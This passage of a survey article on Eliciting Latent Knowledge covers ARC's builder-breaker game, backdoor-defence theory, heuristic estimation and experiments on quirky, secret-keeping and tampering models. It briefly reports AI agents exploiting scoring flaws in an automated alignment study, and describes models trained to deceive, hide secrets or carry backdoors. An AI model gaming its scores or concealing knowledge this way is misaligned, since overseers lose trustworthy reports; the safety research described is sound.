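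Another commenter said that most conceivable bridge designs would collapse at once, yet one could make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. The first critic replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can do the same for AI. Christiano did not expect a bridge to hold in the worst case.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. One was that misalignment is the default, meaning it would result from the strategies people would try without a special effort. The other was that no strategy works everywhere. The first could be true even if one unusual strategy works everywhere, and it could be false in practice even if none does. Christiano's optimism about AI did not depend much on finding such a strategy. He guessed that his greater hopes for new safety techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk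 by perhaps 25–50%. More of the disagreement came from his belief that improvised methods might work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography is Christiano's best precedent for an informal game that later became exact. He writes in *My research methodology* that one could have described the method of early cryptography as telling a story about how somebody learns something about your secret. Researchers only gradually turned such stories into definitions.

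One such story concerns a voter who encrypts "yes" or "no" with a published key, using a method that always turns the same word into the same code. An eavesdropper can learn the vote without breaking the encryption, by encrypting both words with the same key and seeing which code matches. Stories like this led to a definition called semantic security. The voter's method doesn't meet this definition, which roughly requires that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can learn anything about a message from its encrypted form, except perhaps its length.

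Researchers studying zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. Algorithm designers also begin with vague hard cases, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. They can usually tell what an algorithm will do in such a case without drawing the whole network.

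The comparison supports using unfinished definitions at an early stage. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist who has written about impossibility proofs, also describes working in a way that resembles the builder-breaker game. She and her colleagues often alternate between trying to prove that a task is impossible and looking for an algorithm that performs it, switching whenever they get stuck. She warns against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible.

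However, cryptographers' definition of semantic security covers every attacker with limited computing time, including attackers nobody has thought of, so a proof can deal with all of them at once. The breaker in ELK has no similar description of all plausible predictors and reporters. Christiano acknowledged that most theoretical computer scientists move quickly past the informal stage, which he attributed partly to their taste for exact problems. He also noted that very few people were working on AI safety in his way, so it was unclear whether the informal stage had lasted unusually long.

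Definitions do not remove every danger either. A commenter wrote that the history of cryptography had made them much more pessimistic about AI safety, and asked why Christiano did not feel the same. People have broken systems that came with proofs of security, because a proof covers only the attacks its assumptions allow. For instance, a proof may show that nobody can read a message from its encrypted form, but an attacker may still learn the message by measuring how long the computer takes to encrypt it.

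Christiano expected that theorists could usually describe such attacks in advance, and that designers left them open because they had other priorities. He thought that even he could find possible attacks outside the proof for almost any practical system. He said he might become more pessimistic if he examined real cases where experts had been subtly wrong. He also doubted that the analogy was close, because AI safety is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

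For ELK, this means that even after a proof, the breaker would still need to look for plausible worlds that violate the proof's assumptions, rather than for mistakes in the strategy. Before using any algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, Christiano wanted both theoretical analysis and experiments that changed the training procedure in the worst ways the safety argument still allowed.

### What the researchers expected in 2021

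In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues disagreed about how likely they were to succeed. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem at 25%. As a group, they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

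The joint forecast is hard to score because it had no criterion for what would count as significant. The contest in early 2022 brought in many ideas but no solution. Around a year after the report, a reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, wrote that ELK was still an open problem as far as they knew. The reviewer thought the attention to ELK had at least given people a better idea of how quickly such research advances. Christiano's own forecast holds up better, since he had given a 75% chance that no such major progress would come within the year. ARC kept the builder-breaker approach but applied it to more mathematical work.

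Later opinion was also cautious. A prediction market called *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* stood at 74% in July 2025. It resolves to "no" if, for example, somebody solves the worst case in a way that is fairly easy to implement, or shows conclusively that ELK will remain easy in practice up to at least superhuman AI. The market is small, uses play money and lets its creator decide how it resolves, so the figure only roughly indicates what interested people believed.

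## Mathematical results on the worst case

In the game, the players themselves judge whether a story is plausible. Since 2021, ARC has looked for statements precise enough to prove or refute. It started from a question the ELK report left open about how to define the "reason" for a reporter's answers.

### Arguments weaker than proof

Many precisely stated questions are very hard to settle with proofs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied a weaker kind of argument that mathematicians already use. Someone who knows how likely two events are, but not how they are related, can presume they are independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate how likely both are to happen. Anyone who notices a connection between the events can overturn this presumption.

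The main example is twin primes, primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. If *x* and *x* + 2 are prime independently of each other, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*, and infinitely many in total. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but all the connections mathematicians have noticed so far between *x* being prime and *x* + 2 being prime raise the estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair is even.

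Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. They call this program a heuristic estimator and list six properties it should have. For example, its estimates should add up correctly and be consistent with proofs, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change an estimate.

Simple rules fail this test. One such rule estimates a quantity as the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that the known proofs allow. Let *A* and *B* be quantities about which nobody can prove anything except that each is either 0 or 1. Exactly one of the products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for each, which adds up to 2. The researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

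### Flagging outputs that look good for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to use such arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks good for an unusual reason. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* outlines a plan in which developers first build a detector for catastrophic outputs that the model could fool only deliberately. In the SmartVault, this means cameras that could never accidentally show a stolen diamond as safe.

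The developers then need an explanation, in a formal language, of why the detector normally finds nothing wrong during training. This explanation might be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. If the detector finds nothing wrong on a new input for some other reason, an alarm goes off. Let *C* be 1 if the detector reports a catastrophe and *A* be 1 if the alarm goes off. The developers train the model to minimise the average of max(*C*, *A*), so a plan that fools the cameras is penalised as much as an open theft.

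This alarm would only have to detect that something other than a diamond on the pedestal produced the picture of a diamond. Unlike the reporter, it would not have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. However, the plan depends on an exact definition of "the usual reason", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not have. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post, ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. He says he cannot begin to explain how the method would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now.

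### The defender's game

ARC had more success with a different problem, defending against backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) defined a game in which an attacker inserts a backdoor and a defender tries to notice the trigger when it arrives. They meant it as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when subtle cues suggest that it is in training and stops when they are missing.

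The game uses a fixed class of functions, each of which gives 0 or 1 for every string of *n* bits.

1. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger *x\**.
3. The attacker sees *x\** and chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x\**, but it may differ on a random input with a probability of at most *ε*.
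4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *f\** with the trigger. The defender also gets a complete description of the function and can see its values on random inputs. The defender then accepts or rejects the input.

A class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker. A builder's win in the ELK game has the same form, but here the rules define all the possible attackers.

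The defender has a chance because the trigger *x\** is random and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing it. Suppose that each function in the class equals 1 at exactly one input. If the attacker could see *x\** first, the attacker could choose the function that equals 1 at *x\** as *f* and a random other function as *f\**, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender would almost always see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

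| Class of functions | Defender's computing time | Result | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | The lowest possible failure rate is proportional to *ε* times the class's VC dimension, up to the 50% of pure guessing | The VC dimension is large |
| Classes that a fast algorithm can learn from examples | Polynomial in *n* and 1/*δ* | Defendable | *ε* is small enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | The time to evaluate one tree | Defendable | All inputs are equally likely, and *ε* is small enough |
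| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial in *n* and 1/*δ* | Not defendable | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Suppose there are 10 equally likely inputs and the class contains all 1,024 patterns. The attacker picks a pattern at random and flips its value at the trigger, which makes *ε* equal to 1/10. The result is another random pattern, so the defender can do no better than guess at random.

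If *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, the defender can learn the function from a small sample of its values and predict its value at the suspicious input. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs where the attacker changed the function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual value there.

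Decision trees allow a quicker defence. A decision tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer, and a random input follows a given path of *k* steps with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Suppose, as an invented example, that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and *ε* is 2<sup>−60</sup>. If the trigger takes *a* steps through the original tree and *b* steps through the backdoored one, at least a fraction 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup> of all inputs follow the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of them. Since the trees can disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs, *a* + *b* must be at least 60, and one of the two paths must have at least 30 steps. The probability that a random trigger has a path that long in the original tree is below one in a million. The defender can therefore reject every input whose path has 30 or more steps.

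Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree reaches its answer without trying other inputs. They hope similar defences exist for other kinds of functions, but an example by Thomas Read shows these may be difficult to construct. He found a formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input, although each of its gates receives every combination of signals on at least 1/8 of random inputs. A defender who looked for unusual signals at each gate would miss the backdoor.

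### Why analysis has to follow training

The result about Boolean circuits is negative and rests on the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation, roughly speaking, scrambles a program so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from.

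The attacker starts with a function whose values look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates a program that computes it. After seeing the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the correct value everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the value there. The attacker then writes a program that uses this key but outputs the wrong value at the trigger, and obfuscates it. Without the original key, the value at the trigger looks like a random bit, so the defender cannot tell that it is wrong, even when given the whole program and the trigger.

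Winer applies the same reasoning to neural networks. He says most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible. If a model's finished weights could be obfuscated this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. In the backdoor game, a defender with the original key would easily find the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might help in a similar way.

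This changes which strategies a builder can use in the ELK game. In 2021, the builder could train the predictor first and then search the trained model for its knowledge. The breaker can now respond with an obfuscated predictor. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces such a predictor, and Christiano and colleagues think their exact construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and the game's rules require only a plausible counterexample.

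The idea that watching training would solve the problem is also only a belief. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models is flawed, because the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger and a deceptive model has no such restriction. They are particularly wary of defences based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

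### The no-coincidence principle

To follow training, ARC needs some assurance that there is structure to find. Its no-coincidence principle is that if something happens that is extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. *A computational no coincidence principle*, another ARC post, traces the idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked why mathematicians believe that the digits of pi all appear equally often, although nobody has proved it. He answered that there is no sign of a reason for an imbalance, and that an imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

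Winer gives the example of a reversible circuit, which turns each string of *N* bits into a string of *N* bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. If a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation, it leaves every input unchanged with probability 1/(2<sup>*N*</sup>)!. This is 1 in 40,320 for 3 bits and far smaller for 10. If a large circuit does leave every input unchanged, the principle implies that an explanation exists, such as the circuit's second half undoing its first.

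ARC has turned the principle into a formal conjecture and considers it "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda, but says it has not worked on the conjecture directly for a while. On the practical side, Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it must identify structure and use that structure to correct an estimate. He would regard continued failure on simple examples as "a huge red flag".

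### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC now measures its progress against random sampling. The usual way to find out how often a model does something is to run it on random inputs and count. The Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimate, based on the structure of a computation, can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time.

Winer illustrates the difference with prime factors. Each number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated ones, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of these values over all numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, which is about 1.07 billion. If somebody checked 1,000 random numbers and found 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number (invented figures), the values would add up to 40.

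Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. The mechanistic estimate presumes that the values are independent and average zero, so the 1,000 checked numbers are no evidence about the others and contribute only their own small share. It therefore divides 40 by 2<sup>30</sup> and gives about 0.00000004. If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, whereas a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03.

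The mechanistic estimate can also be badly wrong. If every number had an even number of prime factors, sampling would correctly give 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0000009. ARC replies, based on the no-coincidence principle, that there would have to be a reason for such a pattern, and that the estimator could use that reason once somebody supplied it as advice.

The full statement in *Competing with sampling* covers every network of a given design, whatever its parameters. Each network must have an explanation at most a constant number of times longer than its list of parameters. Given this explanation, an estimator must achieve a squared error of at most *ε*² times the variance of the output, as sampling would, in the time it takes to run the network 1/*ε*² times. In an earlier version, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by adding a second, randomly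 chosen input that the explanation cannot depend on. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", because otherwise sampling itself would be a solution, but that term still has no formal definition.

The principle matters for safety because sampling often misses rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so estimating it directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random runs. Someone who knew about the three events and their independence could estimate each event's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

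### What ARC has proved about networks

The principle is unproved in general, but ARC has proved a version for simple networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how the means, the covariances and more complicated relationships between units change from layer to layer, without running any sample inputs through the network.

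For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a squared error of order *ε*², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, and polynomial activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers). It also requires *ε*² to be at most about 1/*n*², but not too small.

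In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their estimates were off by less than 30% even for events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, which that many samples would almost always miss.

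These results are averages over random weights, whereas gradient descent selects the weights of a trained network, so the theorem does not cover the worst case that a breaker would choose. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has begun. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but in 2025 it had only a partial solution. Its White-Box Estimation Challenge invites others to improve on the algorithms for random networks. Contestants' errors can be measured, whereas in the 2022 contest ARC had to judge whether its own counterexamples applied.

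ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle for trained networks. A second algorithm runs alongside training, has access to the same random choices, and builds the explanation as the network develops. Suppose training tries many random sets of weights and keeps one that happens to have an unusually high average output. The finished weights may contain no structure that explains the high average, but an observer who saw the search knows that it selected weights whose average was high by chance.

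The explanation may take as long to produce as the network, which would double the computation needed for training. *Competing with sampling* calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Doubling the computation exceeds the 2021 game's limit, so ARC has relaxed that limit. It has also given up strategies that look only at the finished model.

ARC's present plan would combine these parts by watching training, turning the structure it finds into advice for an estimator, estimating how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training the model until the estimate is low enough. Winer also lists problems that have received less attention, such as realistic inputs and what counts as a good outcome. Progress on the plan so far has been in estimating how often a model produces outputs that a detector would flag as catastrophic. ELK begins with outputs that fool the detector,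 and for those ARC still relies on mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Theorems about truthful answers

Other researchers have tried to prove directly whether anyone can guarantee truthful reports. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's answer as the outcome of a marketplace of knowledge sources, where payments between sources measure how much each one changes the answer. If the sources have private knowledge and the relevant knowledge is contested, no Groves mechanism (a standard type of payment scheme) can be truthful and efficient and also balance the payments. "Truthful" here means that honesty is each source's best choice whatever the others do. If the conditions on knowledge fail, the payments can balance.

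This problem differs from ELK. Friedl and colleagues explain that such mechanisms take the participants' goals as given and reward honesty in the situation at hand. A solution to ELK has to shape the model's goals during training so that it stays honest later, when nobody rewards honesty.

Their own results concern this training problem. They represent the world as a diagram of causes and effects that includes the agent's answer and its score. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable. A football referee who believes and repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful.

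Friedl and colleagues first prove a result that favours the builder. If an agent's observations settle a question, a sufficiently capable agent always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are true. Their second theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" agent simulates the evaluator. This follows closely from the definition, since a robustly capable agent gets the best possible expected score under any change to its environment, and here the score rewards reproducing the evaluator's mistakes.

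The third theorem, which gives the paper its title, covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. This turns the baseline round of the 2021 game into a theorem, but it does not show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

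The theorem assumes indifference between agents that behave identically in training. It therefore does not rule out penalties meant to favour some of these agents over others, such as penalties on a reporter's complexity, its computation time or its use of the predictor's internal values. The case against these penalties still rests on the breaker's stories.

The first two theorems also require that the agent's answer affects nothing else that its score depends on, and that the best answer varies with circumstances. They hold only for almost all such environments. None of the three theorems covers ontology mismatch.

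## Experiments that elicit knowledge from existing models

In the builder-breaker game, the breaker knows where the diamond is because the breaker wrote the story. An experimenter needs another source of ground truth, but ELK matters most for questions nobody can answer. Researchers therefore use questions they can answer and keep the answers out of the training they want to test. The experiments differ mainly in where the correct answers come from, and this largely determines which part of the ELK problem they reproduce.

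### Knowledge planted by training

One way to be sure that a model knows something is to teach it. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors if Bob appears. In one task, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob's version counts a sum as right if the first digit of the result is one too high, so the model should reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78. In another task, Bob considers a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers trained eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 such tasks.

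They then looked for the correct answers in the models' activations, the numbers a network's layers compute to produce an output. Their main tool was a probe, a simple classifier that uses one layer's activations to score how likely a claim is to be true. They trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

This is close to the baseline strategy in the ELK game, with the probe as the reporter, and it has the same ambiguity. A probe that reports the truth and a probe that predicts the model's output fit the labels on Alice's questions equally well, and their outputs differ only on Bob's questions.

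The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On the hard questions, probes that had learned Bob's errors averaged 0.53, while probes with the correct labels for Alice's questions averaged 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

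Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output instead. An unwanted reporter of the kind the breaker describes can therefore arise in a real network. Mallen and colleagues mostly avoided such reporters by choosing the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, which requires no answers from Bob's contexts. When they used a varied mixture of prompt formats with one of the models, Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 63% to 41%.

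"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" also tested a simple form of the anomaly detection that ARC had hoped to use. The detector records the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flags inputs with an unusual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. Because the detector only measures statistical distance, it needs no formal explanation of why the model normally behaves well, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a deceptive case whose scores look ordinary.

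Quirky models reproduce a situation in which a model gives false answers while its activations contain the true ones, and in which people can label only easy cases. They don't reproduce ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts differ from people's. Training taught each model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, in the same yes-or-no form that the probe has to produce, so little translation between the two sets of concepts was needed.

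Later researchers planted knowledge that a model uses but denies having. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping models:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice that suits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.
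- A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeys an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and refuses to reveal it.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the baseline, it received only a prompt and the response. In the other conditions, it also received the output of an elicitation technique.

The most effective techniques were simple. The researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the gender and hidden-instruction models, even on questions the model usually refused to answer. Techniques that read the activations also beat the baseline for these two models, but by less. In the abstract, the researchers describe the prefilling techniques as best in all settings, but in the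 results section they call every technique largely ineffective when the auditor asked the secret-word model directly. Asking for the word in another language helped.

Cywiński and colleagues say the result for activations was weaker partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not contain the secret. The SmartVault's predictor, however, needs to represent the tampering to forecast the video. The experiment may therefore understate what a probe could find in a system that has to use its knowledge.

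It is also easy to overstate how well elicitation techniques work. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models on little besides the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret, so techniques that read activations worked unrealistically well on the word model. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They caution that each secret still comes from a single round of training, and that knowledge acquired through a longer, more complicated process may be harder to find. Their previous proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found both prompting and activation-reading techniques effective on a secret-word model.

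Planting knowledge in a model also raises the question of whether the model still believes it. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A post about the work, also titled *Did you lie?*, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, but training might have changed that belief or taught it the sentence as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence of the hidden belief. If the belief is missing, a failed elicitation can't be used to judge the method, because there was nothing to elicit. Cooney and colleagues responded by building 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and checking that reasoning for the hidden belief.

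Methods for making models honest and detecting their lies have had mixed results. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got their best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from training on general examples of not deceiving people. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model that can use the model's own internal states, instead of a separate program that decodes them. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves and found that the detectors barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Larger models that were prompted without this training often did better. An owner who trains a reporter on easy cases needs the kind of generalisation that these detectors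 failed to achieve.

### Answers withheld from the supervisor

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes, the weak model labels the training data and a strong model learns from those labels. The experimenters have the correct labels but use them only to score the result. They hope the strong model will outperform the weak one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind this hope, which is that the strong model already has a good representation of the task and training only needs to elicit it.

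The standard score is again the share of a gap that a method recovers. Suppose a weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, a score of 0.75. A strong model that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would score 0 and would be a human simulator, with the weak model in place of the human.

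In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used this test to see whether AI agents could do alignment research. The strong model was Qwen 3-4B-Base, and its teacher was the much smaller Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

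That figure warrants some caution. Anthropic's researchers report in their technical write-up that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. They think the main difficulty is finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting. The Decoder also reports, in the full headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that the results then "vanished in production".

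The agents could also submit their ideas to a server that scored them using the correct answers, so they could keep what worked and drop what did not. The owner of a SmartVault has no such server for undetectable tampering, so an ELK strategy has to be right without this feedback. A high score shows that some training method could bring out most of the strong model's ability on this task, but it is weaker evidence that people could recognise such a method without the answers.

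Other follow-ups examine the assumptions behind the design. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* studies cases where the weak models face data unlike their own training data. Its method uses several weak teachers and adjusts their weights while the strong model trains. The best teacher usually ended up with the most weight, although nothing in the training identified it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* stresses the need to first find out whether the strong model knows the correct answer, which the basic design assumes.

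*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) theoretically analyses three strategies, including brief training on the weak labels, and each fails the paper's own criteria for success. A strong model trained briefly on the weak labels is not guaranteed to approach the right answers, however much data it gets, because both the weak labels and the other data it could learn from are biased. The paper proposes an alternative with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical to implement.

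Unlike experiments on quirky models, weak-to-strong experiments include a supervisor that makes mistakes and a student that can learn to predict them. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming that the builder has perfect labels. The experiments leave out sensors, tampering and any search for plans that fool the supervisor. They also use tasks for which correct labels exist, so the strong model's extra ability is limited to what people can already describe and check.

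### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to building the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They wrote a program that generates short pieces of Python code. In each piece, the vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then change the list and other parts of the code. Three measurements record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond.

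In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

The researchers divide their data in two. The trusted set contains only simple actions that cannot falsify the measurements, so the measurements serve as correct labels. The untrusted set also contains tampering, and training uses its measurements but not the true labels. In the diamond experiment, the untrusted set has 20,000 pieces of code. All measurements are positive for 10,000 of them, but the diamond is gone in 2,000 of those. A reporter that relied only on the measurements would be wrong about these 2,000 cases.

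A language model serves as the predictor and learns to predict the measurements. The task is to turn it into a classifier that separates real successes from fake ones when every measurement looks good. Three other datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | What should be true | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | The diamond object is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
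| Stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | Three techniques beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Texts | A given condition about a text holds | Whether a revised version has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Functions | A computer function does what its description says | The results of test cases | The baselines did better than the new techniques |

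The ceiling is the score of a classifier trained on the true labels. According to the paper's text, none of the techniques came close to this ceiling on the diamonds, but according to its summary table, four did.

In one of the better techniques, the researchers train a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, then apply it to cases where they all agree. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, people can tell that something odd has happened without knowing where the diamond is. Like some of the outside proposals to ARC, the technique relies on the hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering. The text and function datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think makes the datasets considerably less realistic.

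The baseline strategy failed on these stories. Probes trained only on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Some feature that was associated with success in the simple stories was associated with fake success in the complicated ones. The breaker had claimed only that a reporter trained on easy cases could go wrong on hard ones. This experiment produced an example, although the paper does not identify the feature as a prediction of human belief.

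The poor results on functions have a different explanation. The language model predicted the test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Under the 2021 rules, the breaker has to show that the model knew the correct answer. A model that predicts test results this poorly may not know whether a function is correct, so the poor results are only weak evidence against the elicitation techniques.

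Mallen and colleagues consider it a weakness that the benchmark does not train any correct answers into its models, since a supervisor of highly capable models can assume that they are knowledgeable. Quirky models avoid the uncertainty about whether a model knows the answers, but their training may also put the knowledge in an unusually convenient form, so it is hard to design an experiment that guarantees the knowledge without making it easy to find.

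The benchmark reproduces the gap between sensors and reality, a predictor that has to model tampering, and training data without correct labels for the hard cases. But the researchers didn't train an AI to tamper. They wrote 29 easy and 76 hard action templates by hand for the diamonds, and had GPT-4 invent the tampering plans for the stories. They also didn't search for code or plans that get past the classifier, which is the main danger in the SmartVault.

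### Known facts in unmodified models

Instead of training a model to lie or constructing cases of tampering, researchers can take an ordinary language model and see whether they can extract facts that people have already established. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It takes a question and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. A probe reads the activations for each copy and gives the probability that the answer is right. Let *p*₊ be the probability for "Yes" and *p*₋ the probability for "No". CCS minimises

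(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

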